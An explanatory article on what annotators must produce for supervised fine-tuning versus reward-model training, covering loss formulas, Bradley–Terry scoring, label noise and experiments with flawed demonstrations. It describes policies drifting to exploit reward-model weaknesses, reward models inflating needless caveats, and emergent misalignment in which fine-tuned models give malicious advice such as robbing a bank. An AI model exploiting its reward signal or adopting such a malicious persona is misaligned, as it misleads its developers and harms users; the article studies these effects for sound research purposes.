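# What annotators must produce for supervised fine-tuning and for reward-model training

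## Written answers and comparisons as training labels

Companies that build AI assistants pay annotators to produce two kinds of training label. For the first, an annotator reads a prompt (a question or instruction to the model) and writes a full answer, called a demonstration, which the model learns to imitate. For the second, the annotator reads two answers to the same prompt, usually both written by a model, and marks the better one. The two answers and the mark form a preference pair, in which the better answer is called the chosen response and the worse one the rejected response.

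A common rule is that a demonstration must be ideal, while a comparison only has to identify the better answer, provided that annotators compare consistently. The rule affects whom a company hires, what instructions it writes and how it checks the work. The standards differ because developers use the two kinds of label differently.

### The four training steps

A language model is first trained on an enormous collection of web pages, books and computer code to predict the next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word, from the tokens before it. This step, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions consistently. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) compares how two models respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B begins with George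 W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama further, gives Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers continue the same next-token training on demonstrations. The model learns to reproduce each demonstration token by token, given the prompt. Lambert's *IFT, Reward Models, & Rejection Sampling* explains that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss calculation, so the model learns only from the words of the answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe SFT as imitation of "human-written ideal responses" in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians with the same title as Lambert's book. SFT gives the model a basic ability to follow instructions,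 along with a style and a format.

For the third step, developers train a separate model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. They train it on preference pairs until chosen responses tend to score higher than rejected ones. Liu and colleagues give a real example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which someone asked two models who the South African president was. One replied "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person preferred that answer. The label records only which reply the person preferred, without scoring either one. A reward model therefore predicts what a particular group of annotators would prefer and reproduces their biases too, as Zhao (2026) explains to students at Brandeis University in *Preference Annotation and RLHF in Practice*.

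The last step, reinforcement learning, trains the SFT model further by trial and reward. The model being trained is called the policy. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Annotators supply no labels at this step. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, the policy can drift towards answers that exploit weaknesses in the scoring. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the SFT model to limit this drift.

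Using human comparisons to tune a policy is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the standard version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, with InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. In that version, demonstrations directly train the model that people will use, while comparisons affect it only through the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the compared pairs.

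Current practice has moved well beyond a single pass through four steps. Production teams keep revising their preference data and reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The InstructGPT recipe used roughly ten thousand demonstrations, most of them written by people, according to Lambert's *Training Overview*. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models, followed by about a million preference pairs and a short round of reinforcement learning in which a program checked the answers. Some 2026 recipes train a group of specialist models and distil them into one. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers often skip preference tuning where a program can check the result, as in much reasoning and agent work.

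Human labels still matter where no such check exists, or where existing models do not yet write good enough answers. Lambert's lecture slides give healthcare and law as examples of fields where developers still need human data. The two standards also apply to labels produced by a model. Developers who fill an SFT dataset with model-written answers still have to filter them for quality, because the new model will imitate whatever remains.

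### One email, two uses

Suppose that a user pastes this email into an assistant and asks for a summary in two sentences:

> Hello all, the venue has double-booked our room, so the workshop moves from 12 May to 19 May. Please send your slides to Priya by 8 May. We will provide lunch, but you will need to book your own train. Best, Tom

A model writes two candidates. Answer A reads:

> The workshop has moved from 12 May to 19 May, and the organisers will provide lunch. Participants should send their slides to Priya by 18 May and book their own trains.

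Answer B reads:

> The workshop has moved from 12 May to 19 May. Participants should send their slides to Peter by 18 May. The organisers will provide lunch and book everyone's train.

Both answers give the wrong deadline, 18 May instead of 8 May. B also names the wrong person, gets the train arrangements backwards, and takes four sentences where the user asked for two. An annotator comparing them should choose A, and that preference label is correct even though anyone relying on A would send the slides ten days late. Because both answers contain the same wrong deadline, the reward model can learn only from their differences in the name, the train arrangements and the length.

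Now suppose the company adds A, the winner, to the SFT data. Training then makes every token of A more likely after this prompt, including the "18". A demonstration can't mark the deadline as a mistake, so training treats the error the same way as the correct parts. This particular date hardly matters, because few other users will ever paste in Tom's email. But a model trained on many summaries whose dates differ from the source may learn to copy dates less accurately. Experiments would have to show how many such examples this takes and how far the habit spreads.

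A usable demonstration would look like this:

The workshop has moved from 12 May to 19 May, and the organisers will provide lunch. Participants should send their slides to Priya by 8 May and book their own trains.

It differs from A by one digit. It keeps to two sentences and takes every fact from the email. Ouyang and colleagues similarly told the people who graded their finished models that a summary should use only information from the input and that a helpful answer should not ramble.

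A workable reading of "ideal" is that the demonstration contains nothing the developer would mind the model repeating. More than one answer to the same prompt can meet that standard. Another good annotator might mention the double-booked room and leave out the lunch, for example. Liu and colleagues observe that qualities such as tone, politeness and safety are hard to capture in a single correct response.

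Comparing A with B doesn't show why consistency is part of the rule, because A is at least as good on every count. A third answer, C, might get every fact right but run to four sentences. One annotator prefers C to A because a wrong deadline does real harm. Another prefers A because it has the two sentences the user asked for. Both preferences are reasonable, but if annotators split evenly on such pairs, the reward model receives contradictory data on how to trade accuracy against length. The usual remedy is to set the priorities in writing beforehand. Zhao (2026), in *From “Labels” to Supervision Engineering*, gives students a sample instruction that ranks factual accuracy first, directness second and concision third. Under that instruction, an annotator who prefers A to C has made an error.

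### The rule as annotators learn it

*Foundations of RLHF*, a beginners' course from the annotator job-listing site aitrainer.work, teaches the rule that a demonstration has to be worth imitating, while reward-model training depends on relative quality and consistency. It also makes the stronger claim that a label that is "directionally correct but inconsistently applied is worse than no label." The site launched its courses in April 2026 and, according to its *AI Trainer Academy is live* (2026), built them around what annotation platforms screen for. The course is therefore decent evidence of what annotators hear before they start, but it is not evidence that the rule is true, and it offers no experiment in support.

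Its argument for the first half of the rule is also weaker than it looks. The course tells annotators that demonstrations must meet an exceptionally high standard because no corrective stage follows SFT. But its own account of the pipeline has two more steps after SFT, which developers run to get better answers than SFT alone produces. Those steps might repair a careless demonstration, but the order of the steps alone doesn't show whether they do.

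The second half of the rule combines a claim about people with one about training. The first claim is that people find it easier to compare answers than to write them. Liu and colleagues hold this view, and Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls it a core intuition for why preference data works so well. The second claim is that a reward model can learn what it needs from relative judgements, even when neither answer is good. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, annotators might find comparison easy but still produce labels too noisy to use.

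Lambert and Zhao appear to disagree about whether models can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong. Lambert writes that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense, and that models can still learn from such pairs if they are well labelled. Zhao lists the same situation as a way for preference data to fail, because an annotator who must choose between two answers full of invented facts gives the reward model noise to train on. Much of the conflict goes away once we consider whether the annotator can see a real difference between the answers. Answers A and B are both wrong, but A is plainly less wrong. If B had been a two-sentence summary whose only fault was a different wrong deadline, a forced choice would have been close to random. So the quality of the answers probably matters less than the size of the gap between them, although bad answers may well produce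 more pairs with no clear gap.

Annotators need to be consistent with a sound written standard, not just with themselves or with colleagues who share their bias. The course tells annotators that they need not be right every time so long as they are reliably calibrated, and it warns that platforms often treat inconsistency as a higher risk than occasional error. But an annotator who always prefers the longer answer is also consistent, and the course warns elsewhere that this preference trains the model to pad. Zhao argues that errors with a pattern do more damage than random ones because the model learns the pattern.

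The claim that an inconsistent label is worse than none must concern a set of labels, since a single label cannot be inconsistent. It most naturally means that annotators apply a criterion, such as the two-sentence limit, to some pairs and ignore it in others. If the claim is literally true, developers would get a better reward model by deleting those labels than by keeping them, which an experiment can check.

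Different parts of the rule need different evidence. Given certain assumptions about how people choose, the mathematics of the training objectives shows what each kind of label has to get right, but not how much a particular flaw harms the model. To measure that, researchers deliberately damage demonstrations or comparisons and test the resulting model. Their findings hold for the models and kinds of damage they tried, and randomly flipped labels differ from a tired annotator's mistakes. Experiments that use the same responses both as demonstrations and as pairs come closest to testing the contrast between the two kinds of label, because only the use of the text changes. The rule also assumes that people can write ideal answers and compare consistently, which studies of annotators can check. Training reports from AI developers record what companies asked annotators to do, so they are better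 evidence of what the companies believed than of what worked. Some labels, such as an annotator's correction of a model's answer or a grade against a list of criteria, fit neither half of the rule and help show where it needs restating.

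## What each training objective requires of its labels

Supervised fine-tuning and reward-model training each minimise a loss, a number that measures how badly a model's predictions fit the labels. The formulas for these two losses largely explain why supervised fine-tuning needs ideal demonstrations and reward-model training needs relative comparisons.

### The loss on a demonstration

For SFT, the loss on one demonstration is

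−log π(y₁ | x) − log π(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the demonstration, and π is the probability the model assigns to each token given the prompt and the preceding tokens. A token with probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a token with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. Training lowers the loss by raising these probabilities, whether or not the tokens are correct.

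Suppose a company collects many summaries of Tom's email, and 10% of them wrongly give the deadline as 18 May. Let q be the probability that the trained model gives the right date. The average loss on the date is −0.9 log q − 0.1 log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.9, where it equals 0.33. A model that got the date right 99% of the time would have a loss of 0.47, so further training would pull it back towards the annotators' error rate. The same applies to tone, length and any other feature, so the ideal learner reproduces the whole distribution of its targets, including the mistakes. A real dataset may hold only one demonstration for a prompt. The 10% is then a rate across many similar prompts, and the model has to generalise from them.

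Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, show how this limits imitation. They assume that several experts each supply an equal share of the answers to every prompt, and that a fixed measure scores each answer's quality. The ideal learner's distribution is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected quality is the average of theirs and can't exceed the best expert's. This holds even with unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution.

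### How a model can beat its demonstrators

The limit applies to a model that samples answers in proportion to the probabilities it has learned. Developers can instead shift sampling towards the most likely tokens by lowering a setting called temperature. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely token. In the email example, it would then give the right date every time, even though one annotator in ten got it wrong, because its choice amounts to a majority vote among the annotators.

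Zhang and colleagues tested this by training small language models on chess transcripts from the website Lichess, leaving out all players above a chosen rating. At a temperature close to zero, the models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, but the model with a cutoff of 1500 did not surpass its players. They suggest that weak players blunder in different ways, so the vote cancels the blunders, while stronger players vary less. The moves in the 1500 dataset were the least varied of the three, though three datasets are weak evidence for a general law. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

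In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) controlled the errors directly. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, old language model, on simulated experts' statements about invented people and places. Each expert was right about only 20% of the facts and wrong at random about the rest. With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert. The method works because experts who are right give the same answer, while random errors are spread over many different answers.

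Errors that annotators share concentrate on the same wrong answer. If 60% of the summaries gave 18 May because most annotators misread the email in the same way, the model at temperature zero would give that wrong date every time and do worse than its annotators. Abreu and colleagues point out that non-experts often share misconceptions. They show that a model can still surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know, because most of the data on each topic is then correct. This is a reason to let annotators skip prompts outside their expertise.

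Dates and chess moves also suit voting unusually well. A long answer, by contrast, has many good versions, and its typical faults, such as padding or needless hedging, are habits many writers share. Sampling at a lower temperature probably strengthens those habits. The SFT loss therefore doesn't strictly require every demonstration to be ideal. A developer who samples at low temperature can tolerate errors that are rare and unrelated to one another, but needs the most common way of answering to be the right one.

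### Scores from comparisons

Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores, the reward gap:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1.39 gives 80%, and a gap of 4.6 gives 99%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used the formula to train simulated robots and game-playing programs from people's choices between short video clips. They compared the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Ouyang and colleagues applied the same idea to language. For one preference pair, the loss is

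−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes neither the gaps nor the loss. The two flawed summaries of Tom's email could score 2 and 1, or −98 and −99, and the label would fit equally well. A preference pair therefore shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good. This is the mathematical basis for the second half of the rule. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves that with enough comparisons, and under certain smoothness conditions, a neural network's scores approach the true ones up to an additive constant.

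The missing constant does no harm in the next step either. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model has a known best policy, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, write as

π*(y | x) = π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, which cancels, so the scores affect the policy only through their differences. DPO uses the same algebra to replace the score with β log(π/π_SFT), and Z(x) cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's.

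The formula rests on assumptions about how annotators err, and Sun and colleagues give one set that leads to it. They assume that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each annotator perceives this value plus a personal bias and picks the answer that looks better. They also assume that the difference between an annotator's biases toward the two answers follows a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution across annotators, and that this distribution is the same for every pair of answers. If all this holds, according to *Mind the Gap* (2026), the best possible scoring function is the true reward.

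Labels determine the size of the gap between two answers' scores only when annotators disagree. If 80% of annotators prefer one answer, the best-fitting gap is 1.39. If all of them prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the labels determine the order of the two answers but not how far apart their scores should be.

Some uses of a reward model, such as sampling ten answers and keeping the best, require only that it rank answers correctly. Sun and colleagues call this property order consistency: whenever one answer is truly better than another, the reward model gives it the higher score. They prove that a reward model that reproduces nearly all the annotators' choices will rank most pairs correctly, provided that the annotators are nearly always right. With one reasonable choice of constants in the theorem, annotators must be right at least 97% of the time on almost every pair,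 and the guarantee then covers slightly under 80% of pairs. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to aim for the right order than as a guarantee about real datasets.

### Random errors

Now suppose that annotators would choose the better answer with probability P, but that accidents, such as a click on the wrong button, reverse a fraction e of the labels. The better answer then wins at the rate

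(1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

With P = 0.80 and e = 0.2, the rate falls to 0.68 and the reward gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. The order survives, because any P above one half stays above one half as long as e is below one half. Large gaps shrink far more than small ones:

| True preference rate | True reward gap | Rate after 20% of labels flip | Learned reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
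| 80% | 1.39 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 77% | 1.21 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

With a fifth of the labels reversed, no answer can win more than 80% of the time, so no learned gap can exceed 1.39. This matters for reinforcement learning because the size of the gap determines how strongly training favours the better answer. If β is 1, a true gap of 4.60 multiplies the odds of the better answer by 99, while the learned gap of 1.35 multiplies them by less than 4. A weaker penalty would restore some of the lost effect, but not the distinction between a better answer and a far better one. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found the same compression in trained reward models, whose predictions moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped.

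Because people make some mistakes however obvious the difference, Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which is equivalent to flipping 5% of the labels. This adjustment caps the predicted rate of agreement without limiting how far apart the scores can be.

Random errors also raise the number of labels a developer needs. Chowdhury and colleagues design a corrected version of DPO for a known flip rate e and bound its error. The bound is proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it constant takes about 2.8 times as many labels at a flip rate of 20% as with no errors, and 25 times as many at 40%. These figures show how steeply the requirement rises, but they come from an upper bound for a simplified kind of policy and don't predict how many labels a particular project would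 need.

Annotators make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality. In an example from Sun and colleagues, where the quality of a model's answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution, annotators at one skill level label 67.5% of pairs correctly. Doubling their skill, meaning how sharply they respond to a given gap in quality, raises this to 77.8%, and so does doubling the spread in quality between answers. A company can therefore improve its labels by training its annotators better or by showing them answers that vary more in quality.

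All of this relies on averaging. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that it takes 62 labels to estimate an 80% preference rate to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence, but public datasets usually have one label per pair. The averaging therefore has to happen across similar pairs, so an occasional mistake on one pair does little harm if the labels on similar pairs are sound.

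Inconsistently applied labels can be worse than none, as the aitrainer.work course warns, but only when they are very noisy and a developer gives them the same weight as good ones. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labels without flips on close pairs, where annotators split almost evenly, and adds 1,000 more with a flip rate of 40%. Each new label carries a fifth of the signal of an old one, because 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, so the total signal rises by a factor of 1.2, while random variation rises by a factor of about 1.4. The enlarged set is therefore a less reliable guide to the majority view than the original labels alone. For two batches of equal size and equal weight per label, the extra labels help only if their flip rate is below about 29%. If the developer gives them a small enough weight, they help at any rate under 50%.

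### Opposed criteria and shared biases

Random flips leave the order of two answers intact because they favor neither one, but systematic disagreement about criteria can erase that order. In the earlier example, one summary has two sentences and a wrong deadline, and the other is accurate but runs to four sentences. Suppose half the annotators put accuracy first and choose the accurate summary 80% of the time, while the other half put the length limit first and choose the short one 80% of the time. Overall, each summary wins half its comparisons, so the learned gap is zero. The reward model scores the summaries as equal, although hardly any annotator considers them equal. More labels from the same people would only make that estimate of zero more precise.

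When the groups are uneven, the majority's view may not win either. If 60% of annotators favour the accurate summary slightly, choosing it 60% of the time, and 40% favour the short one strongly, choosing it 90% of the time, the accurate summary wins 40% of comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows more generally that when annotators differ in ways the data don't record, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by how often each beats the others. A company adopts this rule by default unless its written instructions settle the conflict first.

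A bias that all annotators share causes a different problem, because it can't be detected from the labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models each choice as the sum of two parts: the true difference in quality, scaled by how much attention the annotator pays, and a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. If the default acts as a bonus attached to each answer, the Bradley–Terry model fits the data perfectly, with the bonus included in the score. Suppose a short answer is truly better by 0.5, but annotators give the longer answer a bonus of 1. The learned gap is then 0.5 in favour of the longer answer. The ranking is wrong even though annotators agree with each other and the loss is low, and collecting more labels only makes the estimate of the wrong gap more precise.

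Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking, even when the majority of annotators is right on every comparison. Xing gives an example with three answers, X, Y and Z, ordered from best to worst. The merits of X are hard to see, while Y is plainly better than Z. Annotators prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 88% of the time. All three majorities are correct, but the best-fitting scores put Y above X. Y's large win over Z raises its score, X's narrow win over Z keeps its score down, and X's win over Y is too narrow to offset this. If annotators were equally inattentive on every pair, the gaps between scores would all shrink together and the ranking would stay the same.

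In this example, no set of scores can reproduce all three rates at once. Xing looked for the same kind of conflict in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. About 4.2% of the variation in the votes was of a kind no scores could fit, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance alone. The excess is statistically clear but small, and a single score per model predicts the votes almost as well as anything could. Attention may not be the cause, since combining votes from many prompts and people can create the same pattern.

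In Xing's model, an even split among annotators can mean that the two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way that is hard to check, such as when the other contains a subtle factual error. The labels look the same in both cases. When attention is low, the information in each label is roughly proportional to the square of the annotator's attention, so half the attention yields about a quarter of the information. For these pairs, a company may therefore learn more by giving annotators more time or the source document than by hiring more people to repeat a quick look.

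"Consistency" therefore covers three separate requirements: annotators must be right more often than wrong, they must apply the same criteria with similar care to every pair, and their errors must not correlate with a feature of the answers, such as length. A company needs evidence from outside the group to detect a shared preference for length, such as expert labels on a sample or test pairs in which the longer answer is known to be worse.

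### What a preference pair leaves out

The simplest thing a plain preference pair omits is how much better the chosen response is. Some companies therefore ask annotators for a grade, such as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Developers have usually converted these grades into hand-picked numbers for training. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried requiring an extra gap between the two responses' reward scores of 3 for the strongest grade and 0 for the weakest. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) objects that such numbers have no basis in a model of how people assign grades. Its method instead learns, during training, the gaps at which annotators move from one grade to the next. The resulting reward models predicted the grade on new pairs to within one step about 85% of the time. Grading is harder than choosing, though, because two annotators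 who agree on the better answer may still disagree on what counts as "significantly" better.

Even a graded comparison doesn't show whether both answers are unacceptable. Christiano and colleagues let people mark two clips as equally good or as impossible to compare. They discarded the pairs that couldn't be compared and, in training, counted each tie as half a vote for each clip. A tie pulls the reward gap towards zero, whether both answers are excellent or both are dangerous. Ouyang and colleagues had to measure absolute quality separately. When they evaluated their models, annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts or harmful advice.

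A preference pair also doesn't show how much of a preferred feature is enough. The SFT loss is lowest when the model matches the demonstrations, so if the model already writes one caveat per answer, as its demonstrations do, training doesn't push it to add a second. But if annotators repeatedly prefer an answer with one caveat to an answer with none, the reward model may learn that caveats raise the score and rate three above one, unless the data include pairs in which the answer with too many caveats loses. Because no score marks an answer as good enough, reinforcement learning then keeps raising the score until the penalty for moving away from the SFT model outweighs the gain.

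Pairs drawn from the same prompt don't determine how answers to different prompts compare, because adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores so that the human demonstrations averaged zero before reinforcement learning began. A score of zero then roughly represents a typical demonstration, but one shift for the whole dataset can't correct a separate offset for each prompt. Sun and colleagues point out that the mathematics also allows comparisons across prompts, and they show that such pairs should on average have larger gaps and so more accurate labels. But these comparisons are difficult for annotators, who would have to judge, for example, whether a summary of an email is better than an answer about tax.

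The offset matters little when a developer samples several answers to one prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, but much more when a developer builds an SFT dataset by keeping every answer above a fixed score. Some prompts may then contribute poor answers and others no answers, even if the reward model ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly.

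## Experiments with flawed demonstrations

To measure how much harm a given share of bad demonstrations does, researchers mix good and bad answers in known proportions, fine-tune a model on each mixture and compare the results.

### How much bad data a model tolerates

In one of the most direct tests, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025, *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 answers about code, finance, health or law. Between 10% and 90% of the answers in each set were correct, and the rest were either obviously or subtly wrong. A language model then graded each fine-tuned model's answers to new questions in the same field. The table shows how many of roughly 100 answers the grader rated poor or dangerous when the training errors were obvious.

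| Wrong answers in training | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Serious faults are rare until about half the training answers are wrong, and then increase steeply. The paper's abstract states that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically degrade domain performance", but its results section describes the effect of the same amount as insignificant, and the table supports the results section.

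The abstract's claim may instead be based on the top grade. With 10% of the finance training answers wrong, the grader marked only 16 of the model's answers as excellent, against 89 for the model that the paper plots as "100% correct". That model is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Nobody trained a model on 6,000 correct answers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wrong answers from the effect of fine-tuning. The finance figures suggest that fine-tuning caused the drop, because the number of excellent answers was about the same with 10%, 25% or 50% of the data wrong (16, 14 and 17). The correct answers in the training set may have been plainer than what GPT-4o writes by default.

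There are other reasons for caution. One of the paper's health tables repeats the finance figures, and two of the three authors work for Invisible Technologies, a training-data company with a commercial interest in the answer. The three authors also tested every model at temperature zero, where the model picks its most likely output. Scattered errors in the training data can then have little effect if most examples are correct, as in the chess experiments. That may be why a set with a quarter of its answers wrong did so little visible harm. The harm might be more visible in a product that samples at a higher temperature.

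The kind of error matters as much as the amount. Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, trained 23 small models (270 million to 4 billion parameters) on 11,265 examples and corrupted between 25% and 100% of the answers. When they paired a quarter of the questions with answers to other questions, the models still got about 80% of test questions right. Answers that kept the requested format but contradicted the content did more damage. Many models learned to give such answers when only a quarter of the data contained them, and larger models did so more readily than smaller ones.

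This fits the mathematics of the loss, because contradictory answers all follow one pattern that a model can learn, while mismatched answers have no pattern in common. In the most extreme result, accuracy fell to near zero after Scaria and colleagues reversed the letters in a quarter of the answers. That result has little bearing on annotators, who don't make this kind of error. The study also has no baseline model fine-tuned only on clean data.

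Errors may also follow a pattern because they come from the same person. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to reduce the harm. Its method learns a reliability score for each annotator during training. It treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, and gives the guess more weight when the annotator is less reliable. With simulated annotators, the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 5 percentage points on average. However, the labels were choices from a fixed list. Written demonstrations have no such list to guess from, so the method would need changes to handle them.

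### When bad answers spread to other subjects

Flawed demonstrations can also change what a model does on subjects the demonstrations don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws, and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Good advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. When someone asked the model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its first suggestion was to rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

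To explain this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into separate features. One feature responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They argue that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Bad advice is more likely to come from a malicious or sarcastic character than from a helpful one, so training on it strengthens that character and all its other habits.

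The amount of bad data needed to cause misalignment varied widely. In sets of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only once 75% of the examples were insecure. The feature became more active with as little as 5% bad data, when the behavioural tests still found nothing. Ouyang, T and Jin found no misalignment from code even when 90% of the examples were wrong, and none from finance until more than half the answers were wrong. The two teams used different graders. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that measured rates depend on the grader and its thresholds, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. None of these percentages is a safe limit for a company to write into a contract.

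Later work suggests the danger is narrower. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept over 90% of the gain on the intended task. The misalignment can also be easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues removed nearly all the misalignment caused by insecure code with just 120 examples of secure code.

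All these experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a model. An honest annotator's mistakes are probably less likely to have this effect, because they are mixed with good answers and don't suggest a malicious author. A batch of demonstrations that share a fault, such as health answers that all discourage people from seeing a doctor, is a greater risk.

### Wrong answers that still teach

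Some experiments seem to contradict the rule that demonstrations must be ideal. Most involve reasoning, where a model writes out its working, called a trace, before giving a final answer.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 reasoning traces from another model. Before this training, Qwen averaged 54.2% on four sets of mathematics problems (the paper's table prints 56.7%, which doesn't match the four scores beside it). It averaged 66.3% after training on traces that all reached the correct answer, and still averaged 63.1% when all the traces reached a wrong answer.

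Li and colleagues then damaged the correct traces. Replacing 70% of the digits with random ones, which produces statements like "1+1=3", only lowered the average to 62.0%, although replacing every digit lowered it to 2.7%. Shuffling all the reasoning steps did more harm than the 70% replacement and removed nearly all the benefit of training. When they deleted the steps and left only the worked solution, the model did worse than before training. Qwen could already do arithmetic. It seems to have learned from the traces how to check its work and backtrack when an approach fails, which a trace can demonstrate even if its sums are wrong.

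*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in smaller models. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Gemma-2-2B reached 29% accuracy after training on correct human solutions, 38% after training on correct traces from a larger model, and 40% after training on that model's wrong traces. The result reversed on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach an exact target. Training on correct traces led to 36% accuracy, and training on wrong ones led to 16%.

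The final answer is a poor guide to the quality of a trace. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the larger model's traces with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six, while four of ten traces with correct answers had fundamental flaws. In one, the model counted the same combinations twice and reached the right total by luck. To test the effect of bad reasoning, they asked the larger model for traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Gemma scored 23% when none of the traces were flawed, 18% when a quarter were, 14% when half were and 8% when all were. Without fine-tuning it scored 12%. Models can therefore learn from mostly sound reasoning with minor errors, but thoroughly bad reasoning leaves them worse off than no fine-tuning. These scores are the best each model reached on the test at any point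 in training, so they are somewhat inflated.

Filtering by final answer can remove useful traces. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered traces scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, while one trained only on the 421 traces with correct answers scored 43.3%. The unfiltered set had the advantage of size, but filtering had also removed many of the long attempts at hard problems.

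A good test score doesn't show that a model has learned to reason well. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning traces swapped between unrelated problems solved 82% of problems like those in training, but never wrote a valid trace. This is harmless if only the final answer matters, but the demonstrations have failed if a teacher wants to show the working to a pupil or a safety team reads it to check for bad behaviour.

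The rule still holds after these results, but errors matter less in intermediate steps that nobody reads, provided the method is sound. A summary like the one of Tom's email has no such steps, so the reader sees any errors in it.

### Small sets of good answers

The best-known evidence for ideal demonstrations is LIMA, an assistant that Zhou and colleagues made in 2023 by fine-tuning a model on only 1,000 high-quality examples. It was competitive with models trained on far more data. Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it style and format. If so, a few excellent examples should be enough. The developers of Llama 2 reached a similar view of their own demonstrations that year.

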